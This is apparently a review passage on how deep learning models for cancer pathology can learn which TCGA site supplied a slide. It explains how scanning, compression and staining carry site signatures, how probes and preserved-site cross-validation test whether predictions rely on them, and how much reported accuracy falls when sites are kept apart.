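According to *Multimodal Deep Learning for Prognosis Prediction in Renal Cancer* (2021), various institutions taking part in TCGA digitised the slides. *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* (2019) reports a mix of scanners for the prostate cancer slides, including Aperio and Hamamatsu machines. *Convolutional neural networks can accurately distinguish four histologic growth patterns of lung* (2019) names only the Aperio AT Turbo, and *GICPIdb* (2026), a database of gastrointestinal cancers, names only the Aperio ScanScope CS. These accounts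 could all be partly right, since they concern different cancers, but none establishes who scanned the whole archive.

Alternatively, central laboratories may have scanned the slides. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *The Cancer Genome Atlas* describes the hospital's role from 2009 to 2015 as TCGA's central laboratory for processing tissue, known as the Biospecimen Core Resource. A file listing from the Broad Institute also attributes sample records to a second organisation, the International Genomics Consortium. Sites sent at least some glass slides with their frozen specimens, so a central laboratory would have had slides to scan. But The Cancer Genome Atlas' *Biospecimen Core Resource* doesn't list scanning among the laboratory's functions, which include checking the pathology, collecting clinical data and extracting DNA and RNA. The list covers only the "important functions", so the omission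 is weak evidence against central scanning.

It is still unclear which image features reveal the site, and they may differ between frozen and diagnostic slides. A site's scanner could help identify it if the sites scanned their own slides, but not if a central laboratory scanned them all on one machine with the same settings.

Even with central scanning, the scanner could still help identify the site. If a laboratory replaced its machine or changed the settings, slides from sites that contributed before the change would look different from those of later sites. Two central laboratories with different equipment could also create two recognisable groups of sites. The International Genomics Consortium complicates this because it is also one of the large contributing sites in Dehkharghanian and colleagues' test, where it supplied slides of 23 cancer types.

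The term "acquisition site" can mislead because Dehkharghanian and colleagues use it for the institution that supplied the tissue, while readers may take it to mean the place where the image was captured. Accurate prediction of the supplier is not evidence that a network has identified a scanner.

### Resolution, compression and noise

TCGA's slides were scanned at different resolutions, some at about 0.25 micrometres per pixel (×40 magnification) and others at about 0.5 (×20). Without correction, the same cell would look twice as wide in a ×40 image as in a ×20 image. Howard and colleagues gave all their tiles the same scale, 299 pixels for 302 micrometres, so their network could not have used the apparent size of cells to detect the scan resolution. Subtler traces might remain, because shrinking a ×40 scan to this scale averages more of the original pixels together than shrinking a ×20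 scan does, and so removes more noise.

Compression is a stronger candidate. JPEG, a common format, divides an image into small blocks and discards some fine detail from each, with more lost at lower quality settings. Fu, Jung and colleagues, in *Pan-cancer computational histopathology reveals mutations, tumor composition and prognosis* (2020), analysed 17,396 slides from 28 cancer types. Howard and colleagues cite this work as finding that JPEG quality strongly confounded classification tasks in TCGA, which could happen if different sources used different settings.

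Howard and colleagues did not test whether their own networks could detect compression. They acknowledge that compression may be confounded with staining in their results, so the gradient from blue to pink in their map could partly follow differences in JPEG quality. Saving copies of the same slides at several quality settings would separate the two effects. Removing the compression differences from TCGA would be harder, because software can compress the better images further but cannot recover the detail missing from the worse ones.

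There is less evidence that image noise gives the site away. Dehkharghanian and colleagues increased the contrast of some slides until a grainy pattern appeared, most visibly in the empty background, and showed that a layer of KimiaNet responded to such patterns. They think the noise probably extends over the tissue too. They did not test whether the noise differs between sites or whether removing it makes sites harder to predict.

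### Patients or technique?

Across the whole archive, the mix of cancers helps reveal the contributing site. Kheiri and colleagues found mutual information of 1.47 between site and cancer type in the TCGA slides they used, where zero would mean that knowing the site reveals nothing about the cancer type. Within a single cancer type, patients' recorded characteristics predicted the site poorly in Howard and colleagues' test. Because such records are incomplete, the researchers also compared biology with staining in a simulation.

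The experiment used breast cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh only, to minimise differences in laboratory technique. Each version took 23 slides as targets, treated them as if they came from a second site, and mixed them with 46 others. A network was then trained to pick out the targets. The other 46 slides all showed tumours that carried the oestrogen receptor, and they kept their original colours.

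The researchers varied the share of tumours in the targets that lacked the receptor, from none to all 23. This represented a biological difference between sites, and they chose it because the receptor's absence is easy to detect from tissue. They also varied the share of slides with an artificial stain shift, from none to all. The shift increased hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%.

Without the stain shift, the network identified the targets better as more of them lacked the receptor. As the researchers altered the colour of more slides, that relationship no longer held, and performance depended mainly on the stain shift. When all the targets had the shift, the AUROC was 1.00, and it was still 0.934 after greyscale correction. Howard and colleagues note that these figures resemble those for real sites before and after correction. They conclude that networks predict sites so well mainly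 because of differences in technique rather than differences between patients.

The biological difference was deliberately extreme, since real sites don't divide neatly into receptor-positive and receptor-negative ones. The stain shift still outweighed it, which shows that a slight change of colour can be a very powerful cue.

However, the simulation cannot show how much of the real signature comes from staining. The researchers chose the size of the colour change, and none of the 46 comparison slides had it, whereas the colours of slides from real sites may overlap. The network also had only about 15 target slides to learn from in each round of threefold cross-validation, which may be enough to detect a consistent tint but too few to learn what a receptor-negative tumour looks like.

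The similarity to the real results is also weak evidence, because any sufficiently consistent cue can produce an AUROC close to 1. The simulation varied only one biological trait, whereas real patients differ in many, and it did not vary fixation, section thickness, the scanner or compression. The network might have detected a distinctive JPEG setting just as easily as the tint.

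## Does encoding the site mean that a disease prediction relies on it?

No, a model's embeddings can reveal the site even if the classifier that turns them into a diagnosis doesn't use that information. But when researchers deliberately linked site and diagnosis in the training data, many models relied on the site, some far more than others.

"The network has learned the site" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

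| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The image reveals the site | A network trained on site labels names the site of new slides better than chance |
| A model's embeddings contain the site | A probe trained on the frozen embeddings names the site of new slides better than chance |
| The disease prediction depends on the site | The prediction or its accuracy changes when the site cue, or its link with the disease, changes and the tissue does not |

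Howard and colleagues trained networks on site labels and showed that images encode the contributing site. Dehkharghanian and colleagues used probes to show that embeddings encode it too. Neither experiment involved a disease prediction.

### How a classifier can ignore what the embeddings contain

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) formally defines encoding for demographic groups, but the definition also applies to sites. A feature extractor converts an image into an embedding, z, and a second component, h, converts z into a prediction. The model encodes a patient's group if someone could infer the group from z better than chance. The definition does not involve h, so a model can encode the group even if its predictions don't depend on it.

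Suppose an embedding has only two numbers: z₁, which rises with the size of the cell nuclei, and z₂, which rises with the blueness of the stain. If one hospital's slides are always bluer than another's, a probe can identify the hospital perfectly from z₂. If the disease score is z₁, a bluer stain doesn't change it. If the score is z₁ + z₂, a bluer stain raises it. The embeddings are the same in both cases, and so is the probe's accuracy, which therefore can't be used to tell which score the model uses.

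Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, demonstrated the problem with chest X-rays. An earlier study had found that networks trained to detect disease also contained information about patients' race, and had concluded that such networks probably use race in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues trained probes for race on a DenseNet-121 network prepared in different ways. On CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays, the one-versus-rest AUROCs were:

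| Training before the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned race as a shortcut to disease. Yet its embeddings predicted race about as well as those of the disease networks, and even embeddings from a network with random weights contained some information about race.

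Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses some information. They liken it to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. They then looked for signs that the networks used race, partly by checking whether race and disease varied along the same directions in the embeddings, and found no strong evidence of it. However, the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) differed somewhat for Black patients, and the researchers warn that their method could miss weak effects.

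A probe can also miss information that the embeddings contain. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), nearest-neighbour classifiers did little better than chance at predicting race from the embeddings of almost every model, and linear probes failed on some, but a small neural network succeeded. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the probe was too simple.

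### When would knowing the site help?

A shortcut needs both a recognisable site and a label that is unevenly spread across sites. For example, two hospitals might each contribute 100 slides, with 80 positive for a disease marker at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. A network that recognises only the hospital can label every slide from A positive and every slide from B negative. It will be right for 160 of the 200 slides, an accuracy of 80%.

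Its AUROC is also 0.80, because it ranks 6,400 of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs correctly and ties on another 3,200.

This network cannot distinguish between slides from a single new hospital, so it gives them all the same score. Every pair therefore ties, and the AUROC is 0.50.

The network's advantage depends on how unevenly the positive slides are divided:

| Positive at A | Positive at B | Accuracy | AUROC |
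|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the network is still 80% accurate, but calling every slide positive would give the same accuracy. Knowing the hospital doesn't improve the prediction here, however easy the hospital is to recognise.

Howard and colleagues trained a network that evidently encoded some information about the contributing site without depending on it for its success. The network predicted BRCA mutations in breast cancer patients, and the researchers compared it with one that predicted the patients' ancestry. Ancestry varies greatly between sites, while the frequency of BRCA mutations varies little. Slides from Christiana Healthcare clustered together in both networks, though less distinctly in the BRCA one. When no site supplied both training and test data, the BRCA predictions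 still worked, but the ancestry predictions were no better than chance.

A real network would probably combine the site with features of the tissue. If, at both hospitals, one such feature appears in 70% of positive tumours and 30% of negative ones, it gives an AUROC of 0.70 on its own. When 80% of tumours at A and 20% at B are positive, a network that optimally combines the feature with the hospital reaches 0.86. At a new hospital, its AUROC falls to 0.70. A network can therefore rely partly on the site and still do much better than chance elsewhere.

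The network's yes-or-no answers are worse, because they depend only on the hospital even though the network has learned a genuine sign of disease. Based on the hospital alone, the odds that a slide from hospital A is positive are 4 to 1. If the sign is missing, the odds fall to 12 to 7, so "positive" is still the best answer. By the same reasoning, the best answer at hospital B is always "negative".

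### Did KimiaNet exploit the site?

Probes identified the site more accurately from KimiaNet's embeddings than from DenseNet121's. Dehkharghanian and colleagues write in their abstract that KimiaNet "has exploited such medically irrelevant patterns to classify cancer types", but later say only that it "perhaps" uses them. They reason that if a network trained to classify cancers also learns to distinguish sites, it does so because this helps it classify the cancers. Many sites supplied only one type of cancer, so recognizing the site could have helped KimiaNet identify the type.

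But KimiaNet's features could reveal the site better than DenseNet121's even if KimiaNet doesn't use the site to predict disease. DenseNet121 learned from everyday photographs, so its features suit objects such as animals and vehicles. Training on tissue should produce features that respond to finer differences in nuclei, fibres and colour. Those features will also pick up small differences in staining and fixation between laboratories, and so will separate the sites.

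KimiaNet also did better within every cancer type, so recognising the type can't fully explain its advantage. But this doesn't rule out the by-product explanation, because better tissue features would also help to separate breast cancers from different laboratories. Most importantly, the comparison didn't involve KimiaNet's cancer predictions, which would change if they relied on the site.

Some later evidence favours the by-product explanation. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images to produce reusable embeddings. The study used 20,400 lymph node tiles from two medical centres and predicted each tile's centre from its nearest neighbours. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each centre, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.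 A network trained on everyday photographs scored 0.912, just below the lowest-scoring of the 20 tissue models.

UNI, one of the tissue models, scored 0.999. It learned from unlabelled images, so it had no cancer labels for which the site could serve as a shortcut. Evidently, a network can learn to separate sites very well from tissue images without being trained to identify cancers. However, the networks also differ in size and design, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of training on tissue rather than photographs.

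Even if KimiaNet used the site to predict cancer type, it must also have used other information. Dehkharghanian and colleagues point out that Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied 18 cancer types, so recognising the centre would rule out some diagnoses but leave many possible. They contrast this with the classifier that could tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background alone. If KimiaNet relied partly on the site, it should tend to mistake cancers that a site rarely supplied for types that the site supplied often. The researchers did not test for such errors.

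The more recent *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues, 2025) also shows that a model's embeddings contain the site, but not that a disease prediction relies on it. The researchers studied squamous lung cancer slides from five TCGA sites. A linear probe on the embeddings of Phikon-v2, a foundation model, identified the site of 63% of tiles, compared with 34% for a network that the researchers had trained themselves and 20% for guessing. Phikon-v2's tiles also grouped more clearly by site on a map of the embeddings. The researchers took this to suggest that the model "uses" site artefacts, but Phikon-v2 produces embeddings, not diagnoses, and they did not train a disease classifier on top of it.

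### The University of Chicago's slides

Howard and colleagues looked for reliance on the site in the predictions themselves. They trained networks to predict breast cancer patients' genetic ancestry, then examined the errors on slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry. A network that had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry should wrongly assign that ancestry to the site's European-ancestry patients.

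The researchers divided the slides into folds in two ways. In the standard version, every fold contained some Chicago patients, so the network always trained on some of them before being tested on others. In preserved-site cross-validation, all of Chicago's slides were in one fold, so a network tested on Chicago had not trained on any of its slides and could not have learned anything about the site's staining. The mix of ancestries was almost the same in every fold in both versions, so the networks should have trained on similar numbers of patients of African ancestry.

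The networks trained with sites mixed across folds misclassified European ancestry as African ancestry more often than those trained with sites kept separate. Howard and colleagues call this difference dramatic in the 2020 version of their work. The rate of the opposite error was similar in both groups of networks. Howard and colleagues conclude that the networks trained on mixed sites had learned the characteristics of Chicago's slides and used them to predict ancestry.

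However, the 2,206 tiles in the test came from only 20 patients, 17 with African ancestry and 3 with European ancestry. All the mistakes in question therefore came from three people's slides. The researchers tested for significance as if each tile were independent evidence. Tiles from one patient share a tumour and usually a stain, so a single unusual patient could account for much of the difference.

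The error measure is also a problem. According to the caption of the published chart, it is the share of a network's "African" predictions that were wrong. Suppose each patient supplied the same number of tiles, so that 15% of the Chicago tiles came from patients of European ancestry. A network that called every Chicago tile African and a network that guessed at random would then both be wrong in 15% of their "African" predictions, on average. The error would therefore be the same whether a network relied completely on the site or had no information. The share of European-ancestry tiles that each network misclassified would be more useful, since it would be 100% for the first network and about 50% for one that tossed a coin. The Chicago result is consistent with the networks relying on the site, but it is weak evidence on its own.

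### Changing the link between site and diagnosis

A stronger method is to control how closely site and diagnosis go together in the training data, then see what happens to the predictions. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, did this with six foundation models. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when site and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible:

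V = √(χ² / (M × min(r − 1, c − 1))), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here M is the number of training slides, r the number of diagnoses and c the number of sites. For each combination of diagnosis and site, O is the actual number of slides and E is the number expected if the two were unrelated.

The four combinations in the example with hospitals A and B each have an expected count of 50. The actual counts are 80, 20, 20 and 80, so each differs from 50 by 30 and adds 30² / 50, or 18, to the sum. χ² is therefore 72, and V is √(72 / 200), or 0.6. V would be 0 if both hospitals had the same share of positive slides, and 1 if A's slides were all positive and B's all negative.

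Carretero and colleagues built training sets with V at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, always with the same number of slides. Each task had two diagnoses and two sites:

- benign or malignant skin tumours
- lymph nodes with or without breast cancer
- ductal or lobular breast cancer, from TCGA
- adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, from TCGA

They froze the foundation models and trained an aggregator, the component that combines a slide's tiles into one prediction. They tried both ABMIL, which takes a weighted average of the tiles, and TransMIL, which also uses the relationships between tiles. They used fivefold cross-validation and drew ten random training sets for each setting. Site and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test set.

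That choice of test set exposes reliance on the site. The network in the earlier example learned a real tissue sign but classified every slide from hospital A as positive and every slide from hospital B as negative. It is 80% accurate on patients like those it trained on. If half the slides from each hospital are positive, its accuracy drops to 50%, although the tissue sign alone would have given 70%.

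Accuracy fell consistently across models and datasets as V rose. The tissue in the test slides and the amount of training data stayed the same, so accuracy most likely fell because the classifiers relied on the site. This shows that site information in frozen embeddings can affect the predicted diagnosis.

The size of the effect varied. Carretero and colleagues summarised each model by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, which is roughly its average accuracy over the whole range. With ABMIL, the scores in per cent were:

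| Model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast (TCGA) | Lung (TCGA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

KEEP did well on both TCGA tasks but worst of the six models on lymph nodes, so a model that resists the shortcut in one dataset may not resist it in another. The aggregator also mattered, as ABMIL scored higher than TransMIL for five of the six models and by an average of 1.2 percentage points across all six.

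These scores combine a model's accuracy with how much that accuracy falls along the curve. A model that stays at 75% throughout gets the same score as one that falls in a straight line from 100% to 50%, but only the second shows a decline, which is the evidence that a model relies on the site. A low score may only mean that the task is hard.

Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up restricts the number of training slides and covers only two diagnoses and two sites at a time. The TCGA breast cancer task had 204 slides, of which 39 were lobular. TCGA has many more sites, most of them small, and a network might find it harder to learn which of them tend to send which diagnosis. A perfect link between site and diagnosis is also an extreme case, because the training labels then match the site as well as they match the diagnosis. The experiment shows what can happen when the link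 is strong, but it can't show how much any published TCGA model relied on the site.

*Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) describes a harsher test, which reverses the link between site and diagnosis instead of removing it. A hospital whose training slides were mostly positive has mostly negative slides in the test. A classifier that used only the hospital would then fall from 80% accuracy to 20%. Unfamiliar slides alone would not normally push accuracy much below chance, so a result that low would point clearly to reliance on the hospital.

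### Do models that encode the site more also rely on it more?

Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with tighter controls. As they raised V, they kept the total number of slides from each site and the total for each diagnosis the same, and changed only how sites and diagnoses were combined. They expressed the loss of accuracy as a share of a model's above-chance accuracy at V = 0. With two diagnoses, a fall from 60% to 50% is then a complete loss, while a fall from 95% to 79% is a loss of about a third.

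For one test they used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres and four foundation models that produce a single embedding for a whole slide. The centre was almost perfectly predictable from all four. Yet the average loss over the range of V was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. Models that encode the site about equally well can therefore differ almost fourfold in how much the shortcut harms them. (MOOZY's pretraining included the collection that the biopsies came from, which may have helped it.)

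Whether a disease prediction relies on the site seems to depend on how prominent the site is compared with the disease. For each tile, Grisi and colleagues checked which were closer in the embeddings, the nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from another centre or the nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same centre. If the tiles with the same diagnosis are closer, the disease shapes that part of the embeddings more than the centre does. Across the 20 tile-level models, those in which the disease was more prominent lost less accuracy as V rose. In three datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

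In the lymph node dataset, the accuracy of predicting the centre had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the prominence of the disease, so models from which the centre was easier to predict also tended to lose more accuracy to the shortcut. A probe can't show that a particular diagnosis relies on the site, but it can help researchers judge which of several models are at greater risk.

The relationship was weaker, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85, when the researchers tested the classifiers on centres absent from the training data. They had expected this, because accuracy at a new centre depends on both the shortcut and how well the model works on unfamiliar slides. A drop in accuracy at a new centre therefore does not by itself show that a model relied on recognising the training centres.

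## How much reported accuracy disappears when sites are kept apart?

Accuracy usually falls a little when sites are kept apart, and sometimes falls to the level of chance. Across 58 predictions in TCGA, Howard and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by 0.069 on average when no site supplied both training and test slides. In breast cancer, accuracy hardly changed for tumour type and receptor status, but fell to chance for ancestry.

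Preserved-site cross-validation keeps all of a site's patients in one fold, so a network is never tested on patients from a site it was trained on.

### Dividing the sites into folds

Keeping all of a site's patients in the same fold makes it harder to balance the folds. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers can divide the positive and negative patients evenly. When sites stay whole, most of the positive patients could end up in one fold, leaving the network few positive examples to learn from when that fold is used for testing. Howard and colleagues therefore look for the division that spreads the label most evenly.

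Let m(s,c) be 1 if site s is in fold c, and 0 if it is not. Let n(s,f) be the number of patients from site s in category f of the label, such as "positive" or "negative", and let k be the number of folds. The best division is the one that minimises:

Error = Σ [ Σₛ m(s,c) × n(s,f) − (1/k) × Σₛ n(s,f) ]²

The outer sum runs over every combination of category and fold. Inside the brackets, the first term is the number of patients of category f in fold c, and the second is the number an even split would put there. Because the differences are squared, one large imbalance adds more to the sum than several small ones of the same total size.

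There is one constraint for each site:

Σ m(s,c) = 1, summed over the folds c

Since m can only be 0 or 1, each site must join exactly one fold.

Suppose six sites supply the following patients:

| Site | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 25 |
| E | 25 | 15 |
| F | 20 | 20 |

There are 120 positive and 120 negative patients, so each of three folds should ideally have 40 of each. Two possible divisions are:

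| Division | Fold | Positive | Negative | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | C and F | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | D and E | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | A and E | 55 | 25 | 15² + 15² = 450 |
| 2 | B and D | 25 | 55 | 15² + 15² = 450 |
| 2 | C and F | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The total error is 0 for the first division and 900 for the second, so the method would choose the first.

A network that recognised only the site could score an AUROC of 0.68 on these patients with ordinary folds if it ranked them by the share of positive patients at their site. With preserved-site folds, it would have no information about the test sites.

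Six sites can be assigned to three folds in only 729 ways, which a computer can check one by one. With thirty sites there would be more than 200 trillion ways, so Howard and colleagues used optimisation software. The software balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 labels. For seven labels, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed, at least one fold was off by more than ten patients in some category.

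The balance applies to one label at a time. Folds that balance receptor status may still be lopsided for ancestry or stage.

An alternative to isolating the sites is to balance the outcomes within each site. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* mentions both approaches. Balancing removes the link between site and label from the training data, but it can exclude many patients. In the example, equal numbers of positive and negative patients at every site would leave only 180 of the 240 patients.

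Free software can now keep groups together too. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026), which used TCGA gene-expression data rather than images, built its folds with a scikit-learn function that grouped samples by TSS code. But separating the codes doesn't fully separate institutions when a study covers several cancers, because an institution has a different code for each cancer.

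The term "site-stratified" can also mislead. *DPsurv* (2025), a model that predicts survival from slides, used "site-stratified" cross-validation and cites Howard and colleagues. Stratifying by site normally means spreading each site evenly across the folds, as Howard and colleagues did when they trained networks to predict the site. For disease predictions, they recommend keeping each site within a single fold, so the term alone doesn't show which design a study used.

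Some recent work still mixes sites. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) reports that its TCGA data had no site field to split on, although standard TCGA patient barcodes include a tissue source site (TSS) code.

According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), mixing sites across training and test sets is appropriate when a model will be used at the same mixture of sites that supplied its training data. Few TCGA models are meant for that. Even one that is could fail if it relied on the site and one of those hospitals began to treat different patients.

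### What happened to the 58 predictions

Howard and colleagues used the same six cancer types and network design as in their site-prediction tests. They predicted each label twice with threefold cross-validation, once with ordinary folds that balanced the label but ignored the site, and once with preserved-site folds.

The change in AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. With ordinary folds, 56 of the 58 labels were predictable, meaning their AUROC was significantly above 0.5. Of these, 51 had a lower AUROC with preserved-site folds, and 20 were no longer predictable.

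If separating the sites made no difference, about half of the 56 should have declined by chance, so 51 declines are strong evidence of a general effect. But the 51 include declines of any size, and Howard and colleagues describe the effect as small for most labels. For a model with an AUROC of 0.70, the average loss of 0.069 would remove about a third of its advantage over guessing.

The larger losses included:

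| Prediction | Cancer | Patients | Ordinary folds | Preserved-site folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Breast | 905 | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry | Squamous lung | 422 | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry | Colorectal | 483 | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous lung | 270 | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 443 | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| PIK3R1 mutation | Squamous lung | 458 | 0.614 | 0.386 |
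| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 556 | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three-year progression-free survival | Squamous lung | 227 | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression-free survival | Head and neck | 272 | 0.614 | 0.548 |

Other predictions held up well:

| Prediction | Cancer | Effect of separating sites |
|---|---|---|
| HER2 receptor | Breast | No difference |
| Tumour grade | Head and neck | No difference |
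| Lobular or ductal type | Breast | Minimal loss |
| Oestrogen and progesterone receptors | Breast | Minimal loss |
| Tumour grade | Clear cell kidney | Minimal loss |
| TP53 mutation | Breast, head and neck, lung adenocarcinoma | Little or no loss |
| BRAF mutation | Colorectal | Little or no loss |
| Microsatellite instability | Colorectal | No substantial loss with most stain corrections |

Most of the labels that remained predictable when sites were kept apart correspond to known differences in how the tissue looks. Pathologists assign grade and distinguish lobular from ductal cancer by looking through a microscope, and tumours with microsatellite instability often contain many immune cells. Ancestry and most rare mutations have no such obvious sign.

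An uneven spread across sites can't by itself explain which predictions failed. In breast cancer, receptor status and TP53 mutations also varied between sites more than chance would explain, but the network could still predict them at new sites. A network probably depends less on the site when the tissue contains a strong cue. Grisi and colleagues' results with foundation models are consistent with this, since models in which the disease was more prominent lost less accuracy to the shortcut.

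The AUROC for predicting ancestry in colorectal cancer was still 0.795 when sites were kept apart, far above the results for breast and squamous lung cancer. The network may have found a signal in the tissue, but several sites with similar patients might also have had similar stains, and preserved-site folds can't remove a cue that sites in different folds share.

An AUROC of 0.589 for predicting survival is modest, but a researcher might still publish it as evidence that slides contain some information about prognosis. In squamous lung cancer, that evidence disappeared when the sites were separated.

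Howard and colleagues tested only for declines in performance, not gains. They explain that they chose this one-sided test because of how their results were distributed. It makes a given decline look more statistically significant than a two-sided test would, but it doesn't affect the AUROCs or the count of 51 declines.

Stain correction didn't prevent the losses either. With different methods of correcting or randomly altering the colours, accuracy still declined for 85% to 89% of predictable labels. The share that became unpredictable fell from 36% to between 18% and 27%.

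### Why can an AUROC fall below 0.5?

Several predictions scored below 0.5 with preserved-site folds, meaning the network ranked positive patients below negative ones more often than above them. PIK3R1 scored lowest in the table, at 0.386. Reversing its predictions would give 0.614, but nobody could have known in advance to do that.

Chance can easily produce such scores for rare mutations, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 12 of 444 patients have a mutation, and the patients are split into three folds, each with four positive and 144 negative patients. If the network guesses at random, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in one fold and about 0.085 when averaged over all three. Roughly a third of such averages would be below 0.415 or above 0.585.

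A shortcut can also make predictions at new sites worse than chance. In the six-site example, suppose a network trained on sites C, D, E and F relies on stain. Suppose also that A's slides look like D's, where most patients were negative, and B's look like E's, where most were positive. The network will then give A's slides low scores and B's slides high scores. But most of A's patients are positive and most of B's are negative, so the AUROC is 0.25. If A's slides looked like E's and B's looked like D's, it would be 0.75.

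Scores should also fall below 0.5 slightly more often than above it. For example, a dataset might have three equal folds and no overall connection between the blueness of the stain and the label. In fold 1, positive slides are bluer than negative ones by 2 units, and in folds 2 and 3 they are paler by 1 unit. A network trained on folds 2 and 3 learns that pale slides are positive, which is wrong in fold 1. A network trained on folds 1 and 3 learns that blue slides are positive, because the average difference there is +0.5, but this is wrong in fold 2. The same happens when fold 3 is the test fold, so all three scores are below 0.5.

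This can also happen with ordinary folds, but randomly dividing several hundred patients keeps the folds similar. Whole sites differ much more, so the effect can be larger.

AUROCs below 0.5, the level of random guessing, inflate the apparent loss. The AUROC for PIK3R1 fell by 0.228, but the first 0.114 of that drop had already brought it to 0.5. The average loss of 0.069 therefore somewhat overstates how much useful accuracy disappeared.

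### Other reasons for a drop

A drop in accuracy when sites are kept apart shows that the reported accuracy depended on having the same sites in training and testing, but not why. The network may have used the site as a shortcut to the label, or it may have used features of the tissue itself but made more errors on unfamiliar stains.

In the six-site example, a network trains on slides from all six sites with ordinary folds and from four with preserved-site folds. Both training sets contain 160 patients, but the second is less varied. A network trained on it may misread a real sign of disease at the other two sites, even if it never learned to associate any site with the label.

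Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested how well twelve pathology foundation models and two older networks detected tumour in four collections of tissue tiles. They made the test images unlike the training images by grouping tiles with similar embeddings and keeping each group in one fold, rather than by separating sites. Average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the collection. In the collection with the largest drop, the ordinary split had put tiles from the same patients in both the training and test sets, so the drop doesn't reflect only the unfamiliarity of the images. Models such as Virchow2 and UNI2 lost about 0.07 on average, similar to the average loss in Howard and colleagues' comparison, although the tasks were very different.

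Uneven folds may have caused some of the losses in colorectal cancer. The AUROC for mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus, fell from 0.788 to 0.712, and Howard and colleagues suspect that poor balance contributed. The folds for microsatellite instability were even more uneven. One organisation had supplied most of the patients with a known result, so one fold contained over three-quarters of them. When the network was tested on that fold, it had been trained on less than a quarter of the patients. The prediction nevertheless held up, which suggests that the signs of instability in the tissue are strong.

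Keeping sites apart can also remove accuracy that came from real biology. Suppose only one hospital sent tumours of a rare subtype that always carries a certain mutation. With ordinary folds, the network can learn the look of the subtype from some of that hospital's patients and recognise it in others. With preserved-site folds, it has no examples of the subtype to train on when that hospital's patients are in the test set. The AUROC would fall even though the network had been using a genuine feature of the tumour. Howard and colleagues point out this limitation.

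Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, propose a way to tell whether a model loses accuracy at a new site because it relied on a shortcut or because the site's slides are unfamiliar. They train one model without any slides from a chosen site and another with slides from only some of the site's diagnoses. For example, the second model might train on a hospital's lung adenocarcinomas but not its squamous cancers. They then test both models on the chosen site's slides.

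If the unfamiliar stain were the only problem, the second model should do at least as well as the first on the squamous cancers, since it was trained on images with the hospital's stain. If it does worse and classifies more of them as adenocarcinomas, it has probably learned to associate the stain with adenocarcinoma.

Kheiri and colleagues subtract the average change in error for the included diagnoses from the change in error for the excluded one. Suppose the error rate rises from 20% to 45% for squamous cancers, the excluded diagnosis, and falls from 20% to 10% for adenocarcinomas, the only included one. The score is 0.25 − (−0.10), or 0.35. A score of 0 indicates no sign of the shortcut, and the maximum is 2. They report that models trained to classify cancers in TCGA depended substantially on the site.

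The combined score could rise even if no more squamous cancers were misread, because greater familiarity might also reduce the error for adenocarcinomas. If that error fell by 10 percentage points and the error for squamous cancers stayed the same, the score would be 0.10. The rise in errors for the excluded diagnosis is therefore the more convincing part of the score.

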